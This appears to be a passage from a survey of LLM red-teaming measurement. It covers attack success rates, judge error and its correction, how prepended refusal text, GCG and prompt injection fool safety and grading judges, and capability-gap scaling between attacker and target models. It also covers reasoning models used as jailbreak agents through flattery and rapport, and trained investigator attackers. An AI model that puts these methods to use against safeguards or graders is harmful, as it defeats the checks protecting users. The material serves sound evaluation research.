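More biographical detail may not add much variety either. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, found that generated prompts were significantly less varied in their wording than human ones. Giving a model a persona made its responses more varied, but a detailed persona helped barely more than a brief one. They studied ordinary training data, not attacks, but their findings are compatible with the PersonaTeaming results, in which generating many personas produced more varied prompts than reusing one detailed expert.

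The evidence supports using generated personas to vary attacks, but not to estimate how a target would treat the people they describe. A dangerous answer is a failure no matter who seems to have asked for it, but a safe answer to a model imitating a rural retiree is weak evidence of how the target would answer real rural retirees. Deng and colleagues recommend that people from the groups concerned review or help write the personas when the stakes are high, and that testers report the personas that didn't elicit harm as well as those that did.

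## Studies of the measurement: what an attack success rate does and does not show

Researchers often compare attack success rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that a new attack beats an old one. In January 2026, Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argued that many of these comparisons have little support, because the rates measure different things or measure them badly. Other studies have since checked judges against human labels, and the results have been mixed and sometimes alarming.

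### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates to survival rates in medical trials. Survival rates of 65% on a new drug and 40% on an old one don't show that the new drug is better if researchers followed its patients for two years and the others for three. An attack success rate estimates the chance that an attack succeeds. That chance depends on the rule for counting successes and on the three parts of the threat model: what counts as a failure, which goals the attacker has, and the conditions of the attack. Comparing two rates makes sense only if they estimate comparable quantities and both experiments measure those quantities validly.

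The counting rule can greatly change an attack success rate. Suppose an attacker has three jailbreaks and three goals, and each jailbreak works on a different goal. The success rate is 100% if the attacker can pick the best jailbreak for each goal, but 33% if the researcher reports the best single jailbreak across all goals. Published papers have called both measures "Top-1".

One of the paper's real examples is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which reported that a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 2, compared with 31% for GCG. The new attack tried 49 sampling settings, which control how random the model's choice of words is, and generated eight replies with each, so it had 392 chances per request. GCG spent 500 steps improving its string of tokens but then got only one reply. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 chances too, for instance by trying 392 of the strings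 it produced during those steps.

The requests used to measure attack success can also be harmless. A 2024 comparison by Chu and colleagues used 160 supposedly harmful requests, and between 31% and 52% of them succeeded without any attack, depending on the model. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found one whose answer would clearly break it, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly allowed. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation. The high success rates in this category are therefore poor evidence that the models were unsafe.

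Comparing attack success rates across kinds of harm has a similar problem, because nobody calibrates the difficulty of the requests. If a model gets beginner-level requests about adult content and expert-level ones about hate speech, the difference in success rates reflects the requests as much as the model.

### Repeated tries

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the formula from the first section. With p = 2%, making 25 tries instead of one raises the success rate from 2% to about 40%, although the target is just as safe as before.

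Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much of the 89% in Huang and colleagues' study might have come from repetition. They took the same 100 requests and had Llama 2 chat models answer each one 49 times under each sampling setting. They also added two settings with more randomness. On the 13-billion-parameter model, a single reply succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly every setting, and the rate changed only at the most random ones. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries, however, rose steadily with randomness. (On the 7-billion-parameter model, the single-try rate rose more clearly as well.)

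This happens because success rates vary widely between requests, which the average hides. With little randomness, a few requests succeeded nearly every time and most never did. More randomness made those few less likely to succeed but gave many of the others a small chance, so the average stayed about the same. Over 49 tries, a small chance on each try becomes a much larger chance of succeeding at least once.

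This also means the formula can mislead when a researcher puts an average into it. The table shows three invented sets of goals with the same average success rate of 2% per try.

| Goals | 1 try | 25 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 2% chance | 2% | 40% | 87% |
| One goal in ten has a 20% chance, the rest none | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| One goal in fifty always succeeds, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

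*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) deals with this by giving each goal its own chance of success, drawn from a flexible curve, the beta distribution. The researcher makes a few attempts per goal, fits the curve and uses it to predict the success rate for many attempts. But a single beta distribution could not represent the results reported in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), where one attack succeeded on nearly every attempt for some goals, rarely for others, and not once in 100 attempts for a large share. The success rate was also still rising at 100 attempts. Other researchers fit power laws in the number of attempts. With any of these methods, it is risky to extrapolate far beyond the number of attempts made.

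Repeating a request is also a strong attack by itself. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of Chu and colleagues' 160 requests unchanged to the smaller Llama 2 chat model 50 times, with sampling set to be very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In Chu and colleagues' comparison, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries, and most stayed below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't directly comparable, but a jailbreak that needs 50 tries should at least succeed more often than sending the plain request 50 times.

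### When the judge is wrong

So far the judge has been perfect. Let a be its false-positive rate, the share of unsuccessful attacks that it counts as successes, and b its false-negative rate, the share of real successes that it misses. The observed rate is then

observed = (1 − b) × true + a × (1 − true).

The first term is the real successes that the judge catches, and the second is the failures that it mistakes for successes. Solving for the true rate gives

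true = (observed − a) / (1 − a − b).

Suppose a judge counts 10% of failed attacks as successes (a = 10%) and misses 15% of real successes (b = 15%). If the observed success rate is 12%, the true rate is (0.12 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.15), or about 3%. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 27 succeeded, and the judge caught 23 of them. It also flagged 97 of the 973 failures, so about four out of five of the 120 reported successes are false. These error rates are realistic. *ATTCK-R* (2026) estimates about 12% and 15% for the judge it used, the best of the three it compared.

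The same judge can also make an attack look weaker than it is. The two kinds of error cancel when the true success rate is a / (a + b), which is 40% here. The judge overstates rates below 40% and understates rates above it, so an attack that succeeds every time would have a measured success rate of only 85%.

Repeated tries greatly increase the chance of a false positive. Even if a target never fails, each reply has a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged. If those errors were independent, the chance of at least one in 25 tries would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, giving a perfectly safe target a success rate of about 93%. The real inflation is probably smaller, because a judge that misclassifies one reply will often misclassify similar ones. Still, even a low false-positive rate can greatly inflate the success rate when the attacker has many tries. A judge that wrongly flagged 3.5% of replies, independently,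 would by itself produce the 83% in the repetition experiment. That experiment did not account for judge error, so it is unknown how much of the 83% reflects successful attacks.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it to language models and added a confidence interval. The correction requires a sample of replies that people have also labelled, and at low success rates the sample has to be fairly large. Suppose the invented judge's error rates were measured on 100 real successes and 100 safe replies, and the 12% on 1,000 attempts. The 2025 paper's formula gives a 95% interval from 0% to about 10%, so the corrected figure of 3% is a better estimate than the raw 12% but doesn't rule out a target that never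 fails.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small pilot sample first and then choosing how many replies of each kind to label. For a target that rarely fails, most of the labelling should go to replies that are actually safe.

The correction can also mislead if a researcher applies it carelessly. It divides by 1 − a − b, which measures how well the judge separates successes from failures. When this denominator is small, any mistake in the estimated error rates has a larger effect on the corrected rate. With a denominator of 0.2, overestimating a by one percentage point shifts a low corrected rate by about five points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges on exam questions in mathematics and biology. In biology, the denominator for one judge was 0.09 on one model's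 answers and 0.38 on another's. Using the same error rates for both models could make the better model look worse, with apparent statistical confidence.

A comparison of attack success rates on two targets can mislead even when the judge is equally accurate on both, because it may make different kinds of errors on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true attack success rate is 50% on both targets, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On target A, it catches 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures. On target B, it catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures. The observed success rates are therefore 46% for A and 60% for B, so B looks less safe although the two are equally safe.

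They also found a published case in which the choice of judge changed which of two models appeared more vulnerable. A rule-based judge scored a jailbreak as successful 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

### Checking judges against people

The most pessimistic evidence comes from Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, and collected the replies that an automatic judge called StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these replies on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. Only 1,437 of them, or 22%, met that standard. (The paper prints 78% beside this number, but the two percentages are swapped.)

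A judge's precision is the share of the replies it flags that are harmful. To correct an attack's success rate, the researchers multiplied it by the judge's precision for that attack. In their main example, this moved Best-of-N from apparently the strongest attack to the weakest. Best-of-N resubmits a request with small random changes, up to 10,000 times in this study, so it has far more chances than any other attack to get a harmless reply flagged by mistake.

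They then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled replies, half harmful and half harmless. Accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of the time on those of a larger Gemma model. Combining judges didn't solve the problem. On some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer, which is a reason for caution about panels such as the five-model vote in Franco's study of Anthropic's models.

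However, the "coin flip" in the title describes only hard cases. StrongREJECT had already judged every reply in the test, rightly or wrongly, to be a successful attack, so the sample left out the plain refusals that make up most replies and that any judge gets right. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested the same HarmBench classifier on 596 replies without this filter, and it was right 90% of the time. That figure is probably too favourable, because the replies came from the set that HarmBench's developers had built to validate this classifier. In a typical experiment, the classifier's accuracy likely falls between a coin flip and 90%, and is closer to a coin flip when researchers make thousands of attempts and report the few that the judge flags.

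Schwinn and colleagues' correction can only lower a success rate, because it multiplies the rate by the judge's precision. They labelled only flagged replies, so they can't tell how many real successes the judge missed. The correction also suits an evaluation that stops at the first flagged reply better than one that collects several. If the judge flags five replies to one request and each has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 71%. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies per request for this reason.

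Gao's comparison of four small judges shows what a correction based only on precision leaves out. People had labelled about 45% of the 596 replies harmful. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Judge | Precision | Harmful replies caught | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
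| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

The same replies could therefore produce a success rate of 3% or 53%. The two Qwen models' rates are much too low because the models miss most of the harm. Multiplying by precision would barely change those rates, since these two models have the highest precision. Gao did not tune the instructions for the three general-purpose models, and better instructions or larger models would probably have improved the results.

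Stronger judges still make substantial errors on some attacks. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge a jailbreak that draws GPT-5 into long specialist discussions. The success rate was 90% when the judge read the full replies. It fell to 70%, within 5% of the human result, when the judge read only the harmful claims extracted from them.

Other studies are more reassuring. In *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026), five people relabelled the results of a jailbreak. The success rates fell slightly, but the ranking of the targets stayed the same. Judges also do better when success is a visible action. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tests attacks on agents, which succeed if the agent carries out a particular step. Its two judges agreed with a human check 94% and 98% of the time, and every error was a failed attack counted as a success.

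People often can't say clearly whether a jailbreak has succeeded. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two researchers labelled 240 replies, deliberately including many on which automatic judges had disagreed. They classified only 132 as clearly safe or clearly harmful, and GPT-4o and Llama Guard each matched their labels on about 78% of those. The other 108 were ambiguous or partly compliant. A better judge can't settle such cases until the researchers decide what should count as a failure.

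### Attacks on the judge

A judge is usually a model reading text that someone else has partly controlled, so it can be attacked too. Gao took replies that the judges had correctly marked as harmful and added harmless text around them, leaving the harmful part unchanged. Putting a sentence of refusal in front changed the verdicts of the three general-purpose models in 39% to 88% of cases. At least one of four such additions changed the verdict in 57% to 100% of cases for these models, and in 3.4% for the HarmBench classifier. The highest figures come from very few replies, because the weakest judge had correctly marked only 16 as harmful.

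A stronger attack, GCG, used the classifier's weights to find strings of tokens that changed its verdict on 21 of 30 replies, even with a small budget. Two people checked a sample of 80 altered replies from the study, and all were still harmful.

These attacks hide real successes, so they make a target look safer. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, instead studied attacks that raise grades, using judges that grade translations, summaries, code and reasoning rather than harm. They started with deliberately poor answers and used 15 methods to get better grades for them. The most effective method combined several prompt-injection tricks. On translations, it raised the grade 94.55% of the time, counting any rise, however small, that the answer's quality didn't justify. When the judge had to choose between the poor answer and a good reference answer, it failed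 to choose the reference 51.06% of the time.

None of the eight defences was clearly best. The strongest, which splits the text into different tokens before the judge reads it, cut the attacks' average success rate from about 60% to 17% but also badly distorted the grades of honest answers. A commercial judging service from Alibaba resisted the standard attacks, but an attack succeeded after the researchers optimised the text and added a long suffix.

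In red teaming, such an attack can happen without anyone intending it, because an attacker model that learns from a judge's scores gets the same reward for fooling the judge as for breaking the target. Schwinn and colleagues included a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores in this way, and tracked several attacks during optimisation. The replies that people labelled did not become consistently more harmful as the attacks progressed. This may be partly because the filter had removed most refusals from the early stages. A separate final judge reduces the risk only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

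### Finding a failure and finding none

Most of these problems disappear when the aim is to show that a failure is possible. One reply can show this without statistics if someone reads it, confirms that it is harmful and checks that the attack followed the threat model's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an existence proof and exempt it from their criticism. Even then, the number of successful attacks is a poor guide to the number of weaknesses, because many attacks may repeat one technique.

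A low success rate has no comparable force, because it describes only the attacker and budget in the experiment. Suppose n independent tries all fail. The largest success probability that would still produce such a run 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n.

After 1,000 failed tries, the chance of success per try could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, another 1,000 tries would have a 95% chance of at least one success. This limit applies only to more tries of the same kind, so an attacker with a better idea could succeed more often.

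*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both points. The FAR.AI research team assembled 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and had one experienced red-teamer design 500 more from the same techniques. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which had to succeed on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

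| Target, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

With the same targets, techniques and judge, the share of successful combinations rose from 6% to 77% for Grok and from 2% to 46% for Gemini. A success rate from random search would have badly understated what a skilled person could do.

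Timm and colleagues estimate from the zeros that an attacker using their tools and random search would have to spend at least $14,200 in each area to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. They add that the result does not guarantee security. The test also excluded every attack that revises its prompts in response to the target, including PAIR, TAP and related search methods. The zeros are therefore good evidence that these two models resist familiar, fixed jailbreaks, but weak evidence about adaptive ones.

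The judge's errors also make the zeros harder to interpret. After comparing the judge with human labels on 600 replies, the researchers estimated that it counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. By the judge-error formula, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach an observed 75%. In biology, the judge missed a third of the successes and had no false positives, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. This may be part of the reason the random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology for any of the four targets. But the judge's miss rate must vary between jailbreaks, because the expert combinations produced ten universal ones in biology on the older Grok 4.3. The researchers acknowledge that they probably undercounted.

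A judge that reports no successes may have missed them all. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor customer transactions, points out that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have labelled some of the replies.

### Reporting that would repair comparisons

Researchers could make their results most useful by publishing the outcome of every attempt, sorted by goal, along with the threat model. Anyone could then recalculate the rate for one try, 25 tries or the best single jailbreak, and compare it with another experiment on equal terms. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often don't explain how they calculated their rates, and that readers usually can't resolve this afterwards without detailed records. When researchers compare attacks directly, they should give each attack and the plain request the same number of tries.

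Researchers should check the requests before they check the judge, and should be able to say why a compliant answer to each request would be a failure. Dropping ambiguous requests helps, but it changes what the success rate measures. Schwinn and colleagues offer a set of 41 requests on which the judges' average accuracy rose to 70%. A success rate on those 41 covers harms that are easy to recognise and may miss subtler ones such as propaganda.

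A judge's errors vary by target and type of attack, so people need to check its verdicts for each. They should label some of the replies it passed as safe as well as those it flagged. Timm and colleagues did both and published the error rates by target and area. The judge flagged two of 100 replies from GPT-5.5, and people found both harmless, so the apparent 2% attack success rate consisted entirely of judge errors. People also make mistakes, and when reviewers rechecked the 84 replies on which judge and human disagreed, without seeing the earlier verdicts, they overturned the human label on 18. The team rechecked only the disagreements, which could only improve the judge's measured accuracy, so including a random sample of agreements would have made the check fairer.

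Researchers who know the judge's error rates for each target can report a corrected success rate and its interval next to the raw rate. Gao also recommends attacking the judge at least once and reporting how often its verdict changes. If no attack succeeds, researchers should report the number of attempts and the type of attacker along with the zero success rate.

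## Experiments that pair attackers and targets of different capability

The experiments so far differ in their requests, judges and number of tries, so comparing their success rates can't show what happens as models improve. Showing that requires running the same attacks on the same requests and changing only the attacker and target models.

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs, drawn from 22 attackers and 29 targets, to find out how far a target's capability can exceed its attacker's before attacks stop working. They used the answer to forecast how human red teamers will fare against future models. The trend across attackers is convincing, but the forecast is much weaker, partly because its parameters don't match the fits in the paper's appendix.

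### Twenty-two attackers and 29 targets

The attackers were 22 open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The targets were the ordinary versions of those models plus seven closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Ordinary models often refuse to write attacks, which would hide how well they can do it. The team trained each attacker on about 1,500 harmful examples to stop it refusing. Some of the models then answered the harmful request instead of writing an attack, so the team trained them further on ordinary instructions. The models' general knowledge barely changed, but some of the Qwen models lost up to 18 points on a test of following precise instructions, which may have made them worse attackers.

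The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subject areas on which random guessing scores about 11%. The attackers scored between 15% and 62%. Each used some or all of PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo on the first 50 requests in HarmBench, with up to 25 tries per request. A request counted as a success if the HarmBench judge flagged any of the replies. For each combination of attacker and target, the researchers kept the success rate of the best attack method.

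An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its exam score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. The highest success rate that any attacker achieved against a target fell slowly as the target's exam score approached 62%, the best attacker's score, and steeply beyond that point.

Part of the trend among attackers probably has causes other than skill at persuasion. A prompt that didn't follow the required template counted as a failed attempt, and weak models produce more of those. Stronger attackers also got more chances because, to save money, the team ran TAP on the closed targets only with the most capable attackers and left the least capable ones out of Crescendo. Taking the best result across methods therefore slightly favours strong attackers. With PAIR alone, the correlation between ability and success was 0.67. It was 0.62 on ClearHarm, a different set of requests, so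 the trend doesn't depend on HarmBench's choice of requests.

The judge is a smaller worry. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a blind human check found that 79% of the replies the HarmBench judge had flagged on a small Qwen model were harmful. With 25 tries per request, false positives inflate all the success rates. They would distort the trend only if the judge made more of them on replies to strong attackers, which is possible because those replies are more likely to be on topic. A second judge scores attempts during the attack. When Panfilov and colleagues changed this judge and kept the attacker fixed, the success rate over 25 tries stayed about the same, and a better judge helped only in picking the best single prompt.

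Success correlated most strongly with scores on the social-science parts of the exam, such as psychology, and less strongly with scores in science and engineering. The researchers speculate that good attackers draw on psychological insight and persuasiveness, and they recommend that developers measure these abilities before release. The correlations are weak evidence for this advice, though it may be good. Models that do well in psychology tend to do well in everything, so all the correlations were high. The science scores were probably also noisier, because the models had to answer without writing out any working. Qwen2.5-32B's chemistry score was 18 points higher after the training that removed its refusals, which is hard to explain as a real gain in chemistry.

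### The curve and the human forecast

For each target, the researchers fitted a line that predicts the success rate from the capability gap:

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The logit of a proportion p is ln(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 3.9 at 98%, so it stretches the ends of the percentage scale. The slope k measures how quickly success changes with the capability gap, and b sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. Converted back to percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve. A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 targets also came close to the success rates on closed reasoning models, which the team had left out of the fit.

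For their forecast, they used the median line across targets, with k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, excluding four early Llama models that didn't fit. They represented a human red teamer as an attacker scoring 0.898, which has a logit of 2.18. Against a target with the same score, the gap is zero, so logit(ASR) is −0.79 and the success rate is 1 / (1 + e^0.79), or 31%. A target scoring 0.95 has a logit of 2.94, so the gap is −0.77, logit(ASR) is 1.73 × (−0.77) − 0.79 = −2.12, and the success rate is 11%. For a target scoring 0.98, the gap is −1.72 and the success rate is 2%.

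The appendix gives the fitted k and b for 27 of the targets, 23 of them outside the excluded group. Of those 23, 19 have a positive b, and only one (Llama-3.2-1B) has a b below −0.79. The median b of the 23 is +1.23 and the median k is 1.45, which changes the forecast a great deal.

| Target's score | Success with k = 1.73, b = −0.79 | Success with the appendix medians |
|---|---|---|
| 0.898 (equal to the human) | 31% | 77% |
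| 0.95 | 11% | 53% |
| 0.98 | 2% | 22% |

The appendix figures come from only two of the attack methods and appear unchanged from the paper's first version, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025). The text of that version gives k = 1.5 and b = −0.7, which matches the appendix's slope but not its intercept. The two extra methods can't explain the mismatch, because taking the best of four methods instead of two can only raise a pair's success rate. The paper also describes attackers as "highly effective" when their ability matches or exceeds the target's, which fits 77% better than 31%. The appendix medians are probably the better guide, and they imply that a human would still succeed on about half the requests against a target scoring 0.95.

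The predicted decline depends on how the capability gap is defined, and the data don't show which definition is right. The researchers compared four. The logarithm of the ratio of the two scores fitted about as well as the logit version (an average R², the share of variation explained, of 0.66 versus 0.64). They chose the logit version because they expected it to work better near the top of the exam, where they had no attackers. But the two definitions give very different forecasts there. Between a human at 0.898 and a target at 0.98, the log-ratio gap is only −0.09. Even with a slope twice as steep to allow for the different scale, the forecast would fall only from 31% to 25%. Nearly all of the logit gap (1.63 of 1.72) comes from the ratio of the two error rates, which was the worst of the four predictors when used alone.

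A nearly saturated exam makes this worse. In the forecast, a rise from 0.95 to 0.98 counts as a bigger jump in ability than a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. If a few percent of the questions have faulty answer keys, a three-point difference at the top may reflect little real difference in ability. The lines also fit worst for the targets that matter most to a forecast, explaining 29% of the variation in success rates against o3 and 31% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with about 80% for most of the Qwen models.

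The human score is also an assumption. Few people could score 0.898 on an exam that covers law, chemistry and philosophy, and doing so wouldn't make them good red teamers. Panfilov and colleagues point out that people reuse a trick that worked on one request when they try the next, which none of the four attack methods does. People can also get a model to write attacks for them, so their ability isn't fixed.

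New attack methods would also shift the curve. TAP, the strongest of the four overall, keeps working at larger capability gaps than the others. A new method that increased b by 2 would raise the published forecast for a target at 0.95 from 11% to 47%.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, Davies reports a 100% success rate in jailbreaking frontier models, although safety improvements have made the attacks much harder. This is compatible with a low success rate over 25 tries, because the 100% figure describes what dedicated human specialists can eventually do. Eventual success is the relevant measure for an owner who needs to keep such specialists out.

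### Are more capable targets harder to attack?

The formula assumes that ability protects a target as much as it helps an attacker, but the fits don't test this. Each fit covers one target, whose score is constant, so k reflects only differences between attackers, and any effect of the target's ability is included in b. If only the gap in ability mattered, b would be roughly the same for every target, but it ranges from −4.15 for Llama-2-7B to 2.98 for Qwen2.5-32B. Those values imply success rates of 2% and 95% when attacker and target are equally able.

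That difference is larger than the effect of replacing the weakest of the 22 attackers with the strongest. The most likely reason is safety training. The early Llama models that the forecast leaves out were unusually robust, and Panfilov and colleagues note that the Llama 2 models also tend to refuse harmless requests, while Llama-3-8B seems to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models are no longer unusually robust, so developers can evidently lose robustness they once had.

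Comparing models from one family removes some of the differences in safety training. The table gives the success rate, calculated from the appendix fits, of an attacker scoring 0.40, about the level of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Target | Target's exam score | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.31 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.63 | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.59 | 56% |

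The larger Qwen model is harder to attack, but by much less than the capability gap suggests. Extending the smaller model's line to the larger gap would give a success rate of 32% instead of 71%. In the Llama family, the more capable target is easier to attack. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) tested a different attack, which exploits a model's reasoning to draw out harmful content. It also found that larger versions of the same model were more vulnerable, including Llama-3.1-70B compared with Llama-3.1-8B. The average increase was about 8 to 12 percentage points, depending on the set of requests. The paper attributes this to larger models following instructions better, including the attacker's. A small model may also be willing to help but unable to produce an answer that the judge counts as harmful.

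The steep fall in attack success once a target is more capable than its attacker depends almost entirely on the seven closed models, because no open target scored above 0.63. The closed models are commercial products with different safety training, and some may have had extra filters. Their capability may have protected them, but so may the money their developers spent on safety, and this experiment can't separate the two.

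### Reasoning models as attackers

The attackers in those 600 pairs all followed a search algorithm that someone else had designed. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) let the attacker plan its own attack. They used four unmodified reasoning models with no special training in attacking. Before sending a message, these models work through the problem in text that the target doesn't see. Each held ten-turn conversations with nine targets, trying to get help with 70 harmful requests.

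Three models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, scored every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 were also targets, so they sometimes scored their own replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an attacker as well. The researchers scored 100 replies themselves, and their scores agreed closely with the models' average.

The reported overall success rate of 97.14% is the share of requests, 68 out of 70, that got the top score at least once from any of the 36 attacker-target pairs, at any point in the conversation. Each request had 360 chances to succeed, ten for each pair. If every pair had an independent 9.4% chance on each request, the 36 pairs together would reach about 97%. The share of individual replies that got the top score ranged from 2.31% for requests about drugs to 7.89% for cybercrime. The 97.14% figure shows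 that nearly every request could get a dangerous answer from at least one target, but it is not the chance that a given attacker breaks a given target.

The breakdown by model is more useful, though these figures are also pooled. An attacker's rate counts a success against any of the nine targets, and a target's rate counts a success by any of the four attackers.

| Model | Role | Requests that reached the top score |
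|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Attacker | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacker | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | Attacker | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Target | 90% |
| GPT-4o | Target | 61% |
| o4-mini | Target | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Target | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Target | 3% |

General ability explains little of this. Qwen3 235B did badly because it kept revealing its tactics to the target and sometimes mistakenly tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 often stopped pursuing the attack after a success or refused to continue. Panfilov and colleagues removed refusals from their attackers before the experiment, so their trend applies to attackers that don't refuse. Someone using an unmodified model also has to get it to comply. Among the targets, Llama 3.1 70B resisted attacks better than several newer models.

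The attackers also had more help than the word "autonomous" suggests. Their instructions explained how the conversation would work, how to respond to a refusal and which persuasive strategies to try. When Hagendorff and colleagues gave the attacker only a brief order to jailbreak the target, it didn't seem able to. The attackers mostly used the listed strategies, with flattery and rapport-building in about 85% of cases. Still, one set of written instructions takes much less work than a search algorithm, and anyone can reuse it.

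To test whether reasoning mattered, the researchers gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before it answers. On ten of the requests, only four of 900 replies got the top score. That supports their view that reasoning is essential in this set-up, although they tried only one attacker that doesn't reason. The older models in the 600 pairs often succeeded without reasoning, so it isn't essential in general. PAIR and TAP presumably do some of the planning that a reasoning model does for itself.

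Hagendorff and colleagues warn of "alignment regression". Each generation of models reasons better, so it can be used to get around the safety training of earlier, less capable ones, and better models could leave the whole population of models less safe. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, since it didn't compare attackers from successive generations. The 600 pairs are better evidence that newer models can be used against older ones. More capable attackers succeeded more often, which implies that a new open model makes every older system still in service easier to attack. Whether the whole population becomes less safe is less certain, because that depends on how quickly owners replace old models and whether the new ones resist better.

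Simple defences may also help. The researchers added a fixed reminder to every message the target received, telling it to refuse if the conversation had been moving towards harm. In this test, which again used ten requests, DeepSeek-R1 got the top score in only five of 900 replies. The researchers didn't measure how often the reminder made targets refuse harmless requests, and the attacker had no chance to adapt its instructions to the reminder.

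### General ability or attack training

The capability-gap curve uses an exam score as a stand-in for attacking skill. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that the score would miss a weak model trained to attack well, and other experiments show that such models exist.

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained an attacker to work backwards from a reply to a prompt that would produce it. They first collected ordinary prompts and the target's replies, and taught the attacker to guess the prompt from the reply. Next, the attacker wrote several prompts for each harmful reply they wanted, and training favoured the ones that made the reply more likely. In later rounds they penalised prompts like those from earlier rounds. The attacker's first discovery was usually to ask the target to repeat the text, and the penalty pushed it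 towards other strategies, such as opening with a summary that the text would naturally follow. For a prompt x and a wanted reply y, the training maximises the average of

log P(y | x) − β₁ log q(x | y) + β₂ log P(x),

where P is the probability that the target assigns to a text and q is the probability that the attacker writes that prompt. The weights β₁ and β₂ control how much variety and natural wording count. The formula closely resembles the one Liao and colleagues used for attacks with images, but its first term is a probability instead of a judge's score. This makes learning easier, because even a failed prompt makes the harmful reply a little more or less likely. The attacker gets useful feedback long before its first success. In exchange, it needs access to the target's token probabilities during training.

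On a subset of AdvBench, an older collection of harmful requests, the trained attackers succeeded on 100% of requests against Llama-3.1-8B and 98% against Llama-3.3-70B. AdvBench isn't a demanding test, and Hagendorff and colleagues decided against using it because they found many items redundant or nonsensical. But being smaller than the target doesn't seem to hinder attackers of this kind much. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, later updated), a survey, reports that investigator models with only 1 billion parameters have jailbroken much larger models.

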